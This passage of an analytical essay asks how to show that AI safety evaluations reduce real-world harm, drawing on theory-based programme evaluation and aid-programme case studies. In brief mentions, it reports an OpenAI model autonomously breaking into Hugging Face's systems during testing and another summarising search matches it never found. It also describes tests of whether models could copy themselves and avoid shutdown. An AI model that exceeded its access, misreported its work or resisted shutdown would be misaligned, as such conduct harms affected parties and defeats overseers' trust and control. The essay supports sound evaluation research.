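# From Passing a Safety Evaluation to Reducing Harm: How the Causal Chain Can Be Built and Tested

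## What it would mean for a safety evaluation to reduce harm

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside body runs on an artificial intelligence (AI) model before release. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write, program and, increasingly, operate other software on their own. Testers try to find out what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards (filters, monitors and refusals) prevent harmful answers. A model passes when its result meets a criterion that the developer or a regulator treats as sufficient for release.

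Governments are starting to rely on such tests too. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The tests and the proposed rules rest on a belief that passing makes the world safer. That belief is reasonable, but people mean several different things by it, and good evidence for one of them can be no evidence for another.

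### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures how well a model does certain tasks, such as finding flaws in software or answering hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. Many of these evaluations run automatically, often with another language model grading the results. When the task is dangerous, a low score is reassuring and counts as a pass.

Propensity evaluations measure tendencies, such as how likely a model is to deceive its user. In safeguard evaluations, often called red-teaming, testers try to get harmful answers past the protections. Human uplift studies test whether a model makes people better at a task by comparing those who have it with those who have only the usual resources, such as an internet search. These distinctions follow NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union.

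CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between testing what a model produces and testing what people manage to do with it. It is worrying if a chatbot produces a correct protocol for growing a pathogen, but this may add little for someone who could have found the same protocol online. Even uplift studies, which test what people manage to do with a model, don't measure harm directly, because testers can't carry out a biological attack to see whether a chatbot helped. They instead measure a proxy, such as how much planning time the model saves, and infer the risk from that.

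Testers have better methods for some of this than for the rest. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on testing capabilities, testing safeguards and comparing models, but leaves open, in a footnote, how outsiders should evaluate tendencies. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that success at a task proves the model can do it, while failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

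### Who runs them

The developer's own staff act first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process for its member companies in which internal teams assess what a model can do and then assess the measures meant to contain it. Outsiders may support either stage.

Several of those outsiders appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, SecureBio tests knowledge of virology, and Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have also examined OpenAI's models. OpenAI also works with two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). It gives outside testers early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and lets some of them read the model's written reasoning. In return, the testers sign non-disclosure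 agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay them, and payment does not depend on the results.

All this depends on the company's goodwill. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and some testers said that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had involved. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that by the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid continuing questions about the science and about the evaluators'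 independence.

### What follows a pass or a fail

Many leading developers have published frameworks that set out in advance how they will respond to particular evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) compares twelve of them. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" tier of dangerous capability needs security controls and safeguards. At the "Critical" tier, OpenAI commits to halting further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Meta's framework also has a "High" tier, but it rules out releasing models that reach it. A "High" rating can therefore lead to release with safeguards at one company and no release at another.

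Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the developer's document describing the model and its tests, gives a typical example of a pass. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model already on general release, and saw no new worrying tendencies in it. It had rated Fable 5's alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, as very low. This judgement compares Opus 5 with another model, but doesn't measure how much harm that other model does in the world.

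Fable 5's case was more complicated. Because the model was so capable, Anthropic released it in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, the same model without the relevant safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic did the same with version 5.1 in September. The model passed for one kind of release and failed for another, so anyone counting passes and fails has to decide how to count such cases. Bengio and colleagues report similar cases from 2025, when several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons.

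### Three claims that people run together

The predictive claim is that models that pass cause less harm than models that fail. The main reason to doubt it is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap": performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They attribute the gap to several causes. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't measure the ability their makers claim, some scores don't carry over to real use, and models can go wrong in too many ways for testers to foresee them all.

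Even if a safety evaluation predicted harm accurately, it would still be an open question whether testing, and acting on the results, leads to less harm than not testing. Similarly, an accurate thermometer reading can predict which patients are in trouble, but they get better only if someone acts on it with a treatment that works.

In a hypothetical example, a flawless test sorts ten models that are ready for release. The six that pass would each do 1 unit of harm a year, and the four that fail would each do 10 if the developers released them unchanged.

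| What the developers do | Harm per passing model | Harm per failing model | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all ten without testing | 1 | 10 | 46 |
| Test, file the results, release all ten | 1 | 10 | 46 |
| Test, repair the four that fail, release all ten | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Test and withhold the four that fail, whose misusers switch to models from elsewhere | 1 | 9, through the other models | 42 |

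If the developers file the results away and release every model, the predictive claim is still true, because there is a tenfold difference between passing and failing models, but the causal claim is false, because the total is 46 with or without the test.

Repair produces the opposite pattern, which is easier to miss. Testing does a great deal of good, cutting total harm from 46 to 10, but the released models now all cause the same amount of harm whether they first passed or failed. An analyst who had only the record of harm after release would conclude that the test predicted nothing. That record means little without knowing what the developer did with the test results. The same reasoning applies to real models. If few people ever misuse Fable 5 for biology, that will not show that Anthropic was wrong to worry about the model's capabilities, because those worries led it to add safeguards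 to the public version.

Withholding the four models reduces the harm done with the developers' own models by 40 units, but it reduces total harm by only 4, because most of the people who would have misused them find a substitute.

The table also leaves out any harm that testing itself causes. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Judging whether testing reduces harm overall means weighing that breach against the harm that testing prevents. Testing could also add to harm if a pass led a developer to drop monitoring it would otherwise have kept. And some harm may come too early for a release decision to stop it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, argues that a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. More broadly,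 Bengio and colleagues say there is limited evidence that current risk-management practices work in the real world.

The claim about a rule is that requiring a pass lowers total harm across all developers. This doesn't follow from simply adding up the effects in the causal claim, because a rule may achieve less than voluntary testing does. Developers who test by choice may be the ones most willing to act on what they learn, while a developer who is forced to test can look for the most lenient tester. A rule can also achieve more. The misusers in the last row of the table could switch models because other developers still offered something just as useful. A rule that bound every developer would remove that option, so it could reduce harm considerably even where each company's own testing does almost nothing to reduce it.

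How much harm the rule prevents depends on which models it covers. Open-weight models are the obvious gap, because anyone can download and run them and nobody can recall them after release. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to say how recent laws in the European Union, South Korea and California would affect risks. The Californian law, SB 53, requires developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents, but does not require them to pass a test.

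### Outputs, outcomes and counterfactuals

Several steps lie between running a test and reducing harm. People who evaluate social programmes write down such steps, with the assumptions behind each, and call this a theory of change.

An output is what an activity directly produces. METR's evaluation report on Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, is an output even if no one reads it.

An intermediate outcome is a change that lies between the output and the harm. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by US CAISI and UK AISI with "concrete improvements in our systems", including through work on safeguards against biological misuse. A stronger safeguard would be an intermediate outcome. It would be progress along the causal chain, but the same number of people might still try to make a weapon and get just as far.

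Harm is damage to people, property or institutions. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam messages, the money that victims lose is harm. A test in which the chatbot writes such messages provides only evidence about that harm.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the activity. Suppose outside testers report a hole in a model's filters and the developer closes it the following week. If the developer's engineers had already found the hole and scheduled the same repair, the counterfactual contains the repair too, and the report made no difference. If they would never have looked, the repair happened because of the report. The public record could be the same in both cases, with a report followed by a fix. The causal claim is much harder to establish than the predictive one because it requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which nobody observes, while the predictive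 claim only compares two groups of models in the world as it is.

Attribution means assigning a given share of a change to one activity. If losses to AI-assisted fraud fall by a fifth in the year after a round of evaluations, attributing half of the fall to the evaluations means claiming that losses would have fallen by only a tenth without them. That claim is hard to establish because banks, police forces and fraudsters will also have changed what they do that year.

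Contribution is the weaker claim that the activity was one necessary part of a set of causes that together produced the change. In the fraud example, the evaluators found that the model would write convincing messages in a bank's name, engineers built a filter, and a monitoring team closed the accounts of people who got around it. The evaluation contributed if those steps together reduced losses and would not have done so without the evaluators' finding. This claim doesn't specify what percentage of the reduction was due to the evaluation, and it allows that a different set of causes might have reduced losses just as well.

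## How theory-based evaluation draws a causal chain and tests it

People who evaluate social programmes faced this problem decades before AI evaluators did. A city might pay for job training and find two years later that trainees are slightly more likely to have jobs than similar people who never enrolled. The difference doesn't show which part of the course helped, or whether the course would work in another city. Often evaluators can't even measure such a difference. *Methodological Lessons Learned from the Process* points out that a suitable control group is very hard to find when a programme covers a whole community. AI testing has both difficulties. It lacks a control group because developers don't release a tested model to half their users and an untested copy to the other half.

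In theory-based evaluation, the evaluator starts from a theory of change and checks each step against evidence. Carol Weiss recommended this in a textbook in 1972. In *Evaluating With Sense*, Chen and Rossi (1983) criticised "black box" experiments, which measure a programme's inputs and outcomes but ignore what happens in between. They argued that modelling the steps in between makes experiments more powerful and makes up for some weaknesses of studies that can't assign people at random. Some thirty years after her textbook, in the Harvard Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going*, Weiss recalled that "for a while, nothing seemed to happen." By then the idea had caught on, although evaluators still disagreed about what counted as a "theory". Weiss meant only the steps that lead from a programme's resources, through participants' responses, to the goal.

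In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Weiss listed the steps that a training course for disadvantaged young people depends on. They have to hear about the course, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to teach skills that local employers want. The young people have to learn those skills and look for work, employers have to hire them, and then they have to stay in their jobs. Any of these steps can fail, so Weiss was not surprised that even the best programmes raised employment by only 5 to 10 percent or so. An evaluator can also use the list to decide what to check first, because if nobody attends, there is no point in waiting two years to measure wages.

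Sometimes an evaluator can stop before the end of the causal chain. To evaluate a stop-smoking course, they only need to find out whether people quit, because medical researchers have already shown that quitting improves health. In AI testing, no intermediate result, not even a repaired filter, is as securely linked to reduced harm.

### White's six principles

Howard White, who then ran an organisation that funds studies of development programmes, wrote in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (2009) that evaluators endorsed this approach more often than they carried it out. He offered six principles for applying it: map the causal chain, understand the context, expect effects to vary, measure impact against a credible counterfactual, check the facts at each step, and mix qualitative with quantitative methods.

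Mapping the chain usually starts with the programme's documents, which rarely include every assumption. White then consults managers, earlier studies, field staff and the people the programme serves. He suggests imagining how an average villager would hear about the project and why she would get involved. An AI evaluator could similarly imagine an engineer who receives a test report two days before a launch, and ask whether she has time to read it and whether she can delay anything.

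The same steps can produce different results in different contexts. In Ghana, repairing schools and supplying textbooks improved enrolment and learning, partly because the schools had almost no supplies beforehand. A nutrition project in Bangladesh was modelled on an apparent success in Tamil Nadu but had no overall effect.

Effects also vary between people in the same place. Extra food helps a malnourished child more than a well-fed one, and a filter might stop a beginner while barely slowing an expert. White wants evaluators to name such groups before they collect data. If they test twenty arbitrary subgroups afterwards, they should expect about one to show a "significant" effect by chance.

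Evaluators usually estimate the counterfactual with a control group, and the main danger is that the two groups differed from the start. White's example is a fund meant to strengthen community ties. Communities with strong ties are more likely to apply, so a simple comparison would credit the fund for ties that already existed. With AI, the bias could instead make testing look harmful. If developers test their most capable models most heavily, those models may well do more harm than lightly tested ones.

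Testing a causal chain includes checking facts, such as whether the programme reached the people it aimed at and whether teachers who took a course used the new methods in class. White thinks evaluators neglect this kind of question. He also warns that some questions only look factual. Receipts may show that a school spent a grant on textbooks, but if the school would have bought them anyway, the grant really paid for something else.

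He argues for mixing methods using the example of a loan scheme for women in rural India. Women took part much less when their household contained several eligible women. A survey alone might have shown this pattern but not the reason for it. When one man complained that his 22-year-old daughter couldn't get a loan because his wife already had one, the evaluators realised that villagers thought of a loan as belonging to the household.

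White would keep the average effect, which is usually the most important number and is needed to calculate cost-effectiveness. He also accepts that some causal chains are too complicated to trace fully. For example, a World Bank study found that electricity reduced birth rates in rural areas. It traced one route, through television and knowledge of contraception, but many others remained possible.

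### Contribution analysis and causal packages

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who worked with the federal auditor-general, developed contribution analysis, a method for programmes without a usable control group. According to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), he introduced it in 1999 as a way to build a credible story from routine monitoring data, and only later presented it as an alternative to experiments. In *Contribution analysis* (2008), Mayne claimed that verifying a programme's theory of change, while paying attention to other influences, gives reasonable evidence that the programme contributed.

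*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) sets out six steps. An evaluator could use them to examine, for example, whether an outside test of a chatbot's fraud filters helped reduce fraud losses.

1. State the cause-and-effect question and decide how sure the answer has to be. The evaluator also checks that a contribution is plausible given the size of the activity. A two-day test of a little-used chatbot can't have done much to a country's fraud losses.
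2. Draw the theory of change, with the assumptions and risks at each link, and list other possible influences, such as new checks by banks.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists on each link.
4. Write the "contribution story", which is the case for saying that the test helped, and find its weak points.
5. Collect new evidence on those weak points.
6. Revise the story, and collect more evidence if it is still weak.

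The evaluator may infer a contribution only if four conditions hold. First, the theory must be plausible. Second, the people running the programme must have done what they planned, which John Mayne calls fidelity. Testers who ran out of time and skipped the fraud filters would not meet this condition. Third, the expected results must have occurred and their assumptions must have held. A developer that shelved the report would break the chain, even if fraud fell that year. Fourth, the evaluator must account for other influences, either by showing that they mattered little or by including them in the explanation.

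BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes a case in which two forestry research centres wanted to know whether their work had improved forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. There was no comparable region to measure against, so the evaluators drew five routes by which the research might have helped, interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. AI evaluators who help write testing standards hope to have an effect by a similar route.

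The method rests on the idea of a causal package, a set of factors that together are enough to produce a result. This idea draws on the philosophy paper *Causes and Conditions*, in which Mackie (1965) argued that what people call a cause is often neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. If a short circuit burns down a house, it does so only because something flammable was nearby, and a dropped cigarette could have burned the house down instead. But the short circuit was a necessary part of the set of conditions that started that fire. In the earlier fraud example, the evaluators' finding was a necessary part of a package that also included the new filter and the monitoring team. BetterEvaluation warns that contribution analysis can't measure how much of the fall in fraud the finding caused.

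Calling the finding a necessary part of a package is a counterfactual claim, because it implies that the package would not have worked without the finding. Palenberg (2023), in *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*, traces how John Mayne's view changed on whether his method, contribution analysis, could or should address such questions. In practice, contribution analysis uses an argument instead of a control group, and that argument still has to address what would have happened if nobody had run the test.

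Realist evaluation, which Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley popularised in 1997, divides the explanation differently, into context, mechanism and outcome. The mechanism is the way a resource changes what people think or decide. For example, two companies might receive the same report of a weak filter. At one, a safety lead can block the launch, so the engineers expect awkward questions and fix the filter. The other is racing a rival and has no such person, so the engineers file the report and leave the filter as it is. The mechanism here is the engineers' expectation that they will have to answer for the weakness, and the context determines whether it operates. If outside reports led to repairs in 60 percent of cases, a realist evaluator would want to know which companies made the repairs. John Mayne found discussions of mechanisms confusing and preferred to talk about packages, but in both approaches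 the evaluator looks for the conditions that a programme needs.

### Process tracing and Bayes' rule

Contribution analysis calls for evidence on weak links but has no rule for deciding how much a given document or interview should count. Befani and Mayne take such a rule from process tracing, a method that grew out of the study of historical events. In process tracing, a single telling observation can outweigh many uninformative ones.

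The arithmetic comes from Bayes' theorem. Let M be the hypothesis that a mechanism operated, for example that an outside report caused a developer to repair a filter, and let E be a piece of evidence. P(M) is the evaluator's confidence in M before seeing E, and P(E | M) is the probability of finding E if M is true. Then

P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) ÷ [P(M) × P(E | M) + P(not M) × P(E | not M)]

Suppose the evaluator starts with a confidence of 0.5 that the report caused the repair, and then finds internal messages in which engineers discuss the report the day before they begin the repair. The probability of finding such messages might be 0.8 if the report caused the repair and 0.2 if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), so the evaluator's confidence rises to 0.8.

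If the evidence is instead a public thank-you to the testers, the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, because a company might well publish one whatever the report achieved. Confidence then rises only to 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.53. Befani and Mayne make the same point about anyone with a stake in a project, who would probably praise it whether or not it worked. This is a reason not to rely heavily on OpenAI's statement that government testing led to concrete improvements, even if the statement is true.

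The likelihood ratio measures this difference. The messages are 4 times as probable if the report caused the repair as if it did not, while the thank-you is only 1.125 times as probable. When pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply. Ten thank-yous from the same press office would hardly be independent, but even if they were, they would raise confidence from 0.5 to only about 0.76, less than the 0.8 from the one set of messages.

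Process tracers distinguish four kinds of test by how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the evaluator again starts with a prior probability of 0.5.

| Test | Evidence that the report caused the repair | Probability if it did | Probability if it didn't | Confidence if the evidence turns up | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
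| Hoop | The report arrived before the repair began | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | The new filter blocks an odd phrase that only the testers had used | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Straw in the wind | The company thanks the testers in public | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Doubly decisive | A full decision log names the report as the reason | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Failing a hoop test rules out a hypothesis, but passing one proves little. Smoking-gun evidence nearly confirms a hypothesis, while its absence means much less, because many real causes leave no such evidence. Doubly decisive evidence would either confirm the hypothesis or rule it out, but an evaluator needs very good records to get it.

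The evaluator tests rival explanations in the same way. Befani and Mayne imagine a region where girls' test scores rise after teachers receive special training. A rival explanation is that a local garment factory closed, leaving girls with more time to study. For this explanation to hold, the factory must have closed, it must have employed many girls, and those girls must not have ended up doing housework instead. These checks are quick, so the evaluator does them first and looks for smoking-gun evidence only for the explanations that pass. Strong evidence that the training helped doesn't rule out the factory closure, because both may have contributed.

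### The chain from an AI test to less harm

For AI, the chain runs from test to finding, decision, remedy, behaviour in use, human action, harm and net harm. The table gives the main assumption behind each link.

| Link | What has to happen | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Test to finding | Testers draw a conclusion about the model from its results | The test brings out what the model can do and how it tends to behave |
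| Finding to decision | Someone with authority over the release acts on the conclusion | The finding arrives in time and changes what that person would have decided |
| Decision to remedy | The developer retrains the model, adds safeguards, limits access or holds the model back | The remedy deals with the underlying weakness as well as the examples that testers found |
| Remedy to behaviour in use | The model gives less harmful help or makes fewer dangerous mistakes after release | The remedy keeps working with real users, including those who try to get around it |
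| Behaviour in use to human action | People attempt fewer harmful acts, carry them out less well, or rely less on bad output | The model's behaviour made a real difference to what people could or would do |
| Human action to harm | Fewer people suffer damage, or they suffer less of it | The actions that changed were ones that would have caused damage |
| Harm to net harm | Total harm falls once the evaluator counts effects elsewhere | Misusers don't simply switch tools, and the testing causes little harm of its own |

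This causal chain fits misuse most easily. If a model does damage while working on its own, the human action may come earlier, when someone gives it access to a company's files or decides not to supervise it. In that case, an evaluator should redraw the middle of the chain rather than invent a malicious user to fit it.

The links also call for different kinds of evidence. An evaluator checking whether a finding changed a decision can study a few people in one company, who leave messages, meeting notes and records of software changes. Process tracing suits this link well if the company gives the evaluator access to these records. Harm is spread across thousands of people who have never heard of the test, and there is no record of why a fraud didn't happen, so the later links depend more on comparisons between groups, places or periods.

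Weiss advised looking for early breaks in the chain, so an evaluator can begin by asking whether any test result has ever changed a release. If none has, there is little point in studying whether tests affect harm by changing releases. The claim passes this first check because Anthropic decided to put safeguards on the public version of Fable 5. That decision doesn't show whether the safeguards work or whether the people they block go elsewhere.

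### What evaluators expect their tests to do

In a 2023 talk, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said that if a company ever released an AI system that could destroy humanity, it would probably be because the company wrongly believed the system was safe or felt that a competitor would otherwise build something just as dangerous. She thought good tests could correct the mistaken belief and give companies a concrete threshold at which all of them could agree to take precautions. She hoped that friendly companies would adopt such standards first and that governments would later make them compulsory.

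Barnes's team was testing whether a model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. One of OpenAI's models at the time searched a file, got a blank result and then wrote a summary of matches it had not found. Barnes felt safe about such models only because they were incapable of the dangerous task. The causal chain is short when a model can't do the damage, because it matters much less whether its filters hold up in use. Once a model is capable enough to need safeguards, as Fable 5 was, the safety claim depends on those safeguards and on what users do to them.

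Barnes concentrated on the links from test to finding and from finding to decision. She expected the most trouble there because tests would be expensive and partly subjective, and companies might not agree to be bound. A shared standard would also reduce substitution at the end of the chain. Barnes worried, too, that testers might do harm by drawing attention to dangerous abilities or by leaking techniques for bringing them out. Any such harm should be counted when calculating net harm.

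Harry Mayne (not the John Mayne of contribution analysis) offers a different theory in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*. In his account, evaluations first show which threats are possible, then measure how severe each one is, and finally help people decide where to put scarce researchers and money. This chain contains no release decision, so a test might change nothing about the tested model and still reduce harm years later by persuading a funder to pay for the right research.

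Both theories can be true. Weiss gives the example of a counselling programme that might help a young woman through emotional support, practical advice, a good role model or a referral to someone else. She advises evaluators to follow several such routes at once. An evaluator who looked only at release decisions would miss all the benefit that Harry Mayne has in mind.

Barnes and Harry Mayne disagree, in effect, about how much harm a test does when it exaggerates danger. Under Barnes's plan, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary precaution or a delay, which may be acceptable when the alternative is catastrophe. Under Mayne's, it draws people and money away from other threats. He concedes that "scary demos" probably bring in more resources than they misdirect, but argues that they also damage the field's credibility and make progress harder to measure. An evaluator therefore needs to know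 how a test is supposed to reduce harm before judging whether it is good enough.

### Straight lines and friendly theories

Critics often complain that causal chains are too linear. Patricia Rogers had some sympathy with this. Looking back on ten years of the approach in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, she remarked that evaluators often used programme theory simplistically. White replies that a chain need not assume that causes run in one direction or that each step guarantees the next, because those are assumptions an evaluator tests. He takes the complaint that chains are static more seriously. Programmes change as people run them, so the original plan an evaluator tests may no longer describe the programme.

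AI models change much faster than nutrition projects. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 within about three months, and evidence about the first version's safeguards may not apply to the second. The chain also contains loops, because misuse after release suggests new tests and misusers can learn tricks from published weaknesses. The map is still useful, but an evaluator should put a date and version number on it, draw the loops, and recheck the earlier links whenever the model changes.

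Unintended effects are easier to miss, because the people who draw the chain tend to include the effects they want. White recommends writing down the critics' theory as well. Managers of social funds, which pay for small community projects, said their work taught local governments by example. Critics said the funds took staff away from those governments and bypassed their procedures. The World Bank's evaluators tested both accounts. For AI, the official theory is that testing leads to repairs. A critic might suggest that a pass gives the developer an excuse to release the model sooner and monitor it less closely. An evaluator could test the claim about monitoring by comparing how much of it a developer does before and after a model passes.

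The more damaging objection is that contribution analysis can confirm whatever its sponsor already believes. An evaluator can find evidence consistent with the sponsor's plausible story and conclude that the programme contributed. *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex, Multi-Site Initiative* (Weitzman and Silver) reports that some researchers doubt whether theories of change deal adequately with rival explanations. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published evaluations and found that the evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the theory. Nielsen and Lemire repeat a colleague's suspicion that some evaluations are contribution analyses in name only, and they propose quality standards that would require evaluators to test alternative explanations openly.

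John Mayne defended his method in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), arguing that a robust theory of change guards against bias and that stakeholders' views of a programme's contribution are not central to the verdict. This only partly answers the concern about bias, because a theory can be detailed, coherent and wrong, and the sponsor usually helps to write it. Weiss had already identified a related danger, that a theory may be so loose that almost any result fits it. She proposed stating in advance what the theory does not mean and does not assume, so that some results would count against it.

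Bayes' rule makes the bias easier to find, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose the sponsor and a critic both start with a probability of 0.5 that a test report led to a repair, and agree that a piece of evidence would have a probability of 0.8 if it did. The sponsor thinks the evidence would have a probability of only 0.2 otherwise, and so raises its estimate that the report led to the repair to 0.8. The critic thinks the evidence would have a probability of 0.8 either way, and so stays at 0.5. They disagree only about how likely the evidence would be if the report hadn't led to a repair, and they can sometimes check this against past cases. If the evidence is a public thank-you, they can collect past reports that led to no repair and count how often the company thanked the testers anyway.

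## Where the causal chain broke in development aid

Managers of three well-studied aid programmes had figures that would have looked much the same if the programmes had achieved nothing. The figures showed malnutrition falling, borrowers travelling to find work, and schools hiring the teachers they had money for. Evaluators learned how little the programmes had changed only by making comparisons that the routine figures left out. Because all three programmes disappointed, they can show how a causal chain breaks but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

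### Extra food and advice in Bangladesh

Malnutrition affected close to 70 percent of young children in Bangladesh when the government, with World Bank support, set up the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project. It was a pilot for a national programme and aimed to cut severe malnutrition by 40 percent and moderate malnutrition by 25 percent in the project areas. For its main component, which cost $39.1 million, the project recruited village women to weigh young children regularly and plot their weight against age on a growth chart. Children who were malnourished or growing too slowly were supposed to get extra food, and their mothers were supposed to get advice. Pregnant women could get both.

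The planners expected most of the benefit to come from the advice. They blamed malnutrition more on ignorance than on poverty, because even the richest fifth of households had malnourished children and some women believed they should eat less during pregnancy.

The project's monitoring data showed malnutrition falling substantially. About halfway through the pilot, before anyone had evaluated it, the World Bank decided to expand the model to the whole country. Save the Children UK then compared project areas with other areas and found no difference. *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, a 2005 report that Howard White prepared for the World Bank's evaluation department, made a more careful comparison. It used propensity score matching, which compares people in a programme with people outside it who had a similar estimated chance of taking part. According to White, this comparison found no significant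 effect on nutrition overall, although the most malnourished children did benefit.

The monitoring data were accurate but covered only the project areas. Malnutrition was falling across the country because rice yields and incomes were rising and rice was getting cheaper.

White's team then worked along the causal chain to find out why the project had added so little. The first step worked, since about 90 percent of eligible women brought their children to be weighed. The chain broke at the next step, selecting children for feeding. The village workers could weigh a child, but when the evaluators showed them sample charts from their training, most couldn't tell which children to enrol. They left out some children who needed food and enrolled others who would gain nothing from it. The official criteria made this worse because they excluded some malnourished children and included children who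 were growing slowly but were probably well fed.

The food didn't always add to what people ate. Some of it went to other family members, particularly when it was meant for a pregnant woman, and some replaced a meal the family would have provided anyway.

The advice failed differently. Many mothers whose children received food said nobody had advised them. Those who took part did learn more about good nutrition, but many didn't act on it. *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition* (White and Masset, 2007) attributes this gap to a lack of resources, including time. For example, poorer women were less likely to eat more during pregnancy, even when they understood that they should.

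Mothers were also often the wrong people to persuade. Men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and when a woman lived with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law ran the domestic work. In more conservative areas, women who lived with their mothers-in-law were less likely to take part. Women in one focus group told the evaluators they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died.

Even if mothers had followed the project's advice perfectly, their babies would have been little heavier. The project tried to make pregnant women gain weight, but a baby's birth weight depends more on the mother's weight before pregnancy.

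The evaluation estimated that simply giving families rice would have cost just over $2,000 per life saved, half the project's cost per life saved. Immunisation in the same country cost $100 to $300 per life saved and prevented more than two million child deaths in two decades. Counting vaccinated children, like counting people who quit smoking, is a fairly good way to track a programme, but counting children enrolled in a feeding programme is much less informative because so much still has to go right after they enrol.

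The successor, the National Nutrition Program, went ahead with the same model. The World Bank's 2005 evaluation credits it with revising the criteria for feeding children and trying again to advise men. But White recalled in 2009 that the Bank's nutrition team was still presenting the pilot as a success in 2006, and that the successor was failing within three years and closed early. The programme's managers shelved the planned impact study because the programme had clearly been run too badly to have an effect. White had an interest in showing that the Bank should have listened to him, but the Bank's own completion report recommended reforms much like those his team had proposed two years before.

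### Loans for people who were leaving anyway

The second programme had much better evidence to support it. In northern Bangladesh, farm labourers have little work and food is expensive in the weeks before the main harvest. Some households send a man to work elsewhere, but others can't afford the bus fare. In 2008, researchers offered 1,292 households a loan or grant of about $9 for the journey. The share sending a migrant rose from 36 to 58 percent, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), an article by the programme's own partners. Households that took up the offer ate about 500 more calories per person per day. A second trial in 2014 raised migration by 25 percentage points in villages where few households received the offer and by 40 points where most did.

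However, an unpublished 2013 trial failed to increase migration, possibly because of political violence that year, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, still named the programme, by then called No Lean Season, one of its top charities in November 2017. Evidence Action, the charity behind it, raised $11 million to reach about 160,000 households (WJCT, 2019).

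Evidence Action also let researchers run a randomised trial of the expanded programme. They chose at random which branches of a local lender would offer the loans, then compared villages served by those branches with villages where nobody offered the loans. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The last column of the table covers only the two districts where the pilots had taken place.

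| Year | Households eligible for the offer | Borrowers who then migrated | Rise in migration caused by the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | Just under two-thirds | 22 points |
| 2017 | 158,014 | Over 90 percent | 4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| 2018 | 143,721 | 70 percent | 12 points |

In 2018 the loans had no effect in the six new districts, although these were next to the old ones and the households looked similar. An earlier draft of the same study, *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022), estimated the overall effect at scale to be 6 points. In the later draft, the effect across all eight districts was indistinguishable from zero in both years.

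Most of the people who borrowed money to migrate in 2017 would probably have migrated without the loan. A manager watching the third column would still have thought that 2017 was the programme's best year, because almost everyone who borrowed did migrate.

*Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019) explains how this could have happened. About a third of households send a migrant every year with or without a loan. About another 22 percent send one only if they get a loan, and the rest stay at home either way. The programme helps the second group, but nobody can tell by looking at a borrower which group he belongs to.

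The lender managed its loan officers with targets. It expected 72,000 eligible households and planned about 40,000 loans, enough for everyone in the first two groups. The officers then found 150,000 eligible households. Local regulations prevented the lender from increasing the number of loans, so it had enough for only 27 percent of eligible households.

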